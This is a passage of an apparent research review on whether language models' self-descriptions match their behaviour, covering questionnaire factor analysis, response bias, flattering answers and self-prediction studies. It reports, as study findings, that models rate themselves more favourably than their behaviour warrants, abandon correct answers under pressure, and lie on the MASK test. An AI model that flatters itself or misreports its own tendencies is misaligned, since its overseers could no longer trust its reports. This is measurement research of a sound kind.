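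The statements covered 12 tendencies, including hedging, excessive refusal and agreement with users, but the researcher grouped them using a factor analysis of the replies from the first 15 rounds. One common rule for choosing the number of factors gave 19, many of them small and apparently due to wording. The researcher compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the five-factor solution for its fit, stability and ease of interpretation. The final questionnaire kept only the 100 of the 240 statements that had a loading of at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on the others.

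To check the factors, the study repeated the analysis on the other 15 rounds and compared the loadings using Tucker's coefficient:

φ = Σ λᵢλ′ᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ λ′ᵢ²)

Here λᵢ and λ′ᵢ are the loadings of statement i in the two analyses. A value of 1 means the loadings are proportional, and researchers usually treat factors as equivalent at 0.95 or more. All five factors reached at least 0.957. The same 25 models supplied both halves, so the result shows that these models answer consistently, but other models might not produce the same five factors.

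Leaving out all of one developer's models at a time is a harder test. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed with their original factor each time. The lowest coefficient for any factor was 0.81 without Anthropic's three models and 0.84 without Google's. Without OpenAI's four, the coefficient for verbosity fell to 0.61, so that factor depends considerably on OpenAI's models.

The confirmatory model fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.528 when each statement could depend on only one factor and 0.646 when it could depend on several, compared with a conventional minimum of about 0.95. According to the study, this index tends to fall as the number of statements per factor rises. A 30-statement version reached 0.813, which is still too low to be a good starting point for testing whether loadings and thresholds are equal across groups or formats.

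### Self-description and rated behaviour

The study then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations. People rated 300 of the replies on the five factors, and three language models judged all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings | Self-description and human ratings, corrected for measurement error |
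| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference (staying within instructions) | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness (caution and refusal) | −0.14 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Boldness (originality and firm opinions) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity (unrequested detail and warnings) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The correction divides the uncorrected correlation by the highest value that the two measures' reliability allows. For verbosity, this gives 0.40 / 0.56 = 0.71. The uncorrected correlation of 0.40 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this agreement is uncertain. Self-described verbosity also had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

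Guardedness is the factor closest to refusal. Its human ratings were the most reliable, so unreliable ratings can't easily explain its result. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. But the correlation was 0.35 on the four requests designed to bring out caution, with an interval that just included zero. Many of the other requests may have given models little reason to be guarded.

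None of the five factors measures admitting ignorance. Statements about confidence under uncertainty counted partly towards the boldness factor, which also includes originality. Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour also involves a change of format, since the self-descriptions are ratings and the behaviour comes from open conversation. Even within the questionnaire, answers to scenario questions did not agree with answers to direct statements about the same tendencies. Poor self-knowledge and the change of format could therefore both contribute to the gap between self-descriptions and behaviour.

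For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings and 0.18 with human ratings, so using AI judges alone would have given a more favourable result. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) without correction for testing several factors, but it's a reason to check self-descriptions against human ratings.

### Questionnaires written for people

Earlier studies mostly gave language models human personality tests. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item questionnaire while playing 100 personas. The usual five-factor model fit the language models' replies poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.24 to 0.58, so the researchers couldn't test whether its loadings and intercepts matched those in people.

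The usual reliability statistic, Cronbach's alpha, was between 0.70 and 0.94, which would normally be acceptable. Alpha rises when answers to different items vary together, whatever the reason. In a separate test, all three models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, including opposites such as being introverted and being extraverted. This tendency can raise alpha even if the questionnaire doesn't measure the intended trait.

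Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated the size of this effect in 56 models. Their method depends on reverse items. "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" indicates the opposite. On a scale with midpoint m, a respondent with trait level θ and response bias b should average

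Forward items: θ + b

Reverse items: 2m − θ + b

Half the difference between the forward and reverse averages gives θ − m, the trait level's distance from the midpoint. Subtracting m from the mean of the two averages gives the bias, b. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4.2 on forward items and 3.8 on reverse items has a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0. With only forward items, it would score 4.2 and look highly neurotic, although its trait level is close to the midpoint.

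Differences in the trait move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. On the five traits, the correlations between the averages were −0.69 to −0.82 across about 21,000 people and +0.61 to +0.81 across the models. If the two averages vary equally, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + r) / 2, so a correlation of 0.68 implies 84%. Meyer and colleagues put the share at 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people.

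These percentages describe variation between models, most of them open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Five of the 56 answered every item with the same number, but the correlations stayed positive without them. The ten commercial models were less biased, but still more biased than people once the researchers allowed for random error in individual people's answers. The bias ran in both directions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain it.

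*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". The same bias could affect questions about knowledge. A tester can check for it by reversing the question. Suppose a model says "Yes" to 70% of items when asked "Do you know the answer?" and to 60% when asked "Is the answer unknown to you?" The first format suggests that it claims to know 70% of the answers, and the second suggests 40%. If the bias is equal in both formats, averaging these figures gives a claim rate of 55%, with a bias of 15 points towards "Yes".

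Presenting statements in pairs can reduce another distortion, the tendency to give flattering answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) told nine models to answer as assigned personas, either honestly or to make the best impression. On rating scales, the instruction to make the best impression shifted scores significantly in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead compared two equally desirable statements, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. However, the paired format usually recovered the assigned personality less accurately, perhaps partly because it collected half as many responses.

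A stable ranking of models in one format doesn't mean that different formats agree. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) found that 20 models largely kept their order on cultural values across roles and topics, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. The 11 models that also answered in Russian largely kept their order across the two languages. But the paper cites another study in which models' questionnaire answers and free-text choices had a median rank correlation of only 0.04.

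### Whether a self-description fits the model that gives it

A model's description of itself could predict its behaviour simply because AI assistants behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* by comparing each model's predictions about itself with its predictions about AI agents in general. They used nine sets of behavioural tests and nine base models, along with versions of three of those models that reason before answering. In the sycophancy test, for example, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject. The correlations below show how well each kind of prediction tracked a model's behaviour across conditions such as these subjects.

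| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| About itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| About AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| About itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| About AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
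| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself worked no better than asking about AI agents in general. The 0.35 needs some caution, because averaging several models' predictions removes noise that a single model's predictions still contain. A fairer test is to compare one model's predictions with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. Those correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so the predictions matched the model's own behaviour only slightly better.

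Models were poor at predicting when they would lie on MASK, which tests whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When models were given a description of the test, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.08. The correlation rose to 0.20 when they were given the exact questions, compared with 0.37 for predictions about AI agents in general.

Models also described themselves favourably, predicting rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on tests where a high rate was harmful. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the interval was too wide to rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

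These results concern tendencies across many situations, so they don't contradict Kadavath and colleagues' evidence that a model's estimate of whether it can answer a particular question contains some information specific to that model. Some of the tests also could detect little self-knowledge because the models were so similar. For example, only about 4% of the reliable variation in which academic subjects they found hard was specific to a model. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, the share was as high as 97%, so failure there is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge, although results on those tasks are also harder to predict from the opening messages.

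### Restraint, calibration and self-description

Even in a simple case, a model can do well on one of the three kinds of honesty and badly on another. Each of the invented models below would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all.

| | Declines | Accuracy when it answers | Stated confidence | Says it would decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 70% | 80% | 100% | 10% |
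| Model B | 0% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Model C | 0% | 40% | 95% | 0% |

Model A shows the most restraint, B is perfectly calibrated, and C describes its own behaviour accurately. Combining these into a single honesty score requires deciding how much each matters, and the right weights depend on the use. A user who can't check answers may prefer A, while a system that filters answers by stated confidence needs B. A user can learn from C's description that it won't hold back, but not which of its answers to trust.

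These studies do not yet show how closely the three measures correlate in real models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both the Epistemic Honesty Quotient's main analysis and the 25-model questionnaire, and the questionnaire has no factor for admitting ignorance. A direct test would give one large set of models the same answerable and unanswerable questions, record their abstentions and confidence, and ask them in separate conversations to predict how often they would abstain on each kind of question.
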